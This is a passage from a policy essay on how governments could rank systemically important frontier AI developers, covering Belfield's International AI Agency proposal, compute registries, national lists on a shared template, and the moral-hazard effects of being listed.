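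Scholars have proposed a stronger body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would grow in stages. Governments would first regulate developers at home. The agency would then help align national rules, monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

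To persuade countries to join, Belfield also suggests a separate agreement that would let them import the most advanced AI chips only if they have a certified system of regulation. He thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

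The scheme would produce unusually good figures on computing capacity. Belfield discusses a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip and regular reports from large data centres. Auditors might also send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle. A late answer could mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

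It would do much less for the rest of the ranking, because an inspector at a data centre can count chips but not the hospitals that depend on the models running there. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against a country that can make its own, as China increasingly can. And the plan relies on AI progress continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

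He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. One of the national systems he hoped to build on, the reporting rules under President Biden's executive order, ended within months of his paper. A ranking could start much sooner if it did not depend on a new agency.

### Three routes to a list

**One global body** would produce the most consistent ranking. It could use one total for each indicator, apply corrections to every developer at once and treat companies from different countries alike. But both the United States and China would have to take part, and the insurers' list showed that one influential member can stop the process. Compute figures are also more sensitive than most bank data, because governments see AI as a source of military power. Each country would worry that the other's officials were using the reported figures to judge how far one was behind the other.

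A group of willing states could begin a ranking without universal agreement. If the group included the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, it would cover most of the best-known developers. It could publish ranges for Chinese companies, clearly marked as estimates, much as bank supervisors estimate a missing return. Without the United States, the group would have to estimate figures for all the largest developers and would have actual returns only from smaller ones.

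This route is politically risky because China might respond by organising its own group with different definitions, which would be harder to merge later. Outsiders would also have good reason to dispute their places in a ranking that used exact figures for members and rough estimates for everyone else.

**National lists on a shared template** would keep legal powers, confidential returns and any appeals within each country's own system. If a court removed a developer from its national list, no global label would contradict the ruling. There are precedents in finance, where many countries already name banks important to their own economies and the FSB's remaining list of insurers depends on national authorities' reports.

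National scores would not be comparable by themselves, because each would be based on its own country's total. The next table gives invented figures for two countries with two developers each.

| Developer | Country | Compute (units) | Score on its national list | Score with a combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | X | 60 | 6,000 | 5,455 |
| Q | X | 40 | 4,000 | 3,636 |
| R | Y | 6 | 6,000 | 545 |
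| S | Y | 4 | 4,000 | 364 |

P and R have the same national score, although P uses ten times as much compute. The two authorities can correct this by exchanging only their national totals, 100 and 10. Each can then score its own developers against the combined total of 110 without sending individual returns abroad. A country with only one frontier developer would still reveal that company's figure by sharing its total, so it would need strict limits on who could see the total.

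National authorities might also be too lenient with companies they regard as national champions. Peer reviews like those in banking could reduce the temptation to be lenient, but would not remove it. A developer's home country may also pay little attention to other countries' dependence on its models. A US authority might not know, for example, that most clinics in a small country used one American model. Those countries could report their dependence themselves, even if they had no frontier developers.

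On balance, national lists look like the best place to start. They need new laws in a few countries but no new treaty. If the definitions match, willing states can combine their totals once they trust one another enough. The OECD could maintain the template while each country kept its own returns. China could use the same definitions without joining the OECD, and could exchange totals later. Passing the first US reporting law would still be the hardest step.

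### What being listed would do to a developer

An official list could help the companies it is supposed to constrain. A developer might advertise its place on the list as proof that it is essential, or customers might assume that listed companies are safer. Lenders might charge a listed company less interest because they expect the government to rescue it, which would give it an advantage over smaller rivals and more freedom to take risks.

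Suppose a listed developer has borrowed $100 billion, and lenders lower its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point because they expect a rescue, saving it $250 million a year. If the duties attached to the list cost it $100 million a year, it is better off being listed. A rival just below the cut-off then has a reason to borrow and grow until it qualifies.

Experience in finance suggests that strong duties can outweigh these benefits. Insurers lobbied to end their list, and banks close to a bucket boundary cut their derivatives at year-end. Companies probably would not have done either if they had valued the label more than they disliked the duties. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from lists that brought extra capital requirements or were about to. A list of AI developers with no duties attached would bring them publicity without such requirements.

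Governments can also create an expectation of rescue without any list. The United States rescued AIG in 2008, five years before the FSB first named any insurers as systemically important. If millions of people and many hospitals depended on one developer, lenders could guess that the government would rescue it, whatever an official table showed. Keeping the ranking secret would not remove that expectation, and it could leave officials less prepared for the developer's failure.

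A minister's promise not to rescue any developer would be hard to believe, but lenders would take it more seriously if a developer could fail without cutting off its customers. Listed developers could therefore have to hold enough money in reserve to run their models for several months, deposit copies of the model weights with an independent trustee, and regularly test moving critical customers to another supplier. These duties are adapted from the failure plans that G-SIBs must prepare, and no AI law appears to require all of them.

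Until such duties exist, the compiling authorities could collect reports and calculate trial scores in private, as insurance supervisors still do with individual companies. Outsiders would have less chance to find mistakes, but delaying the first public list would be easier than withdrawing an official label after lenders and customers had begun to rely on it.
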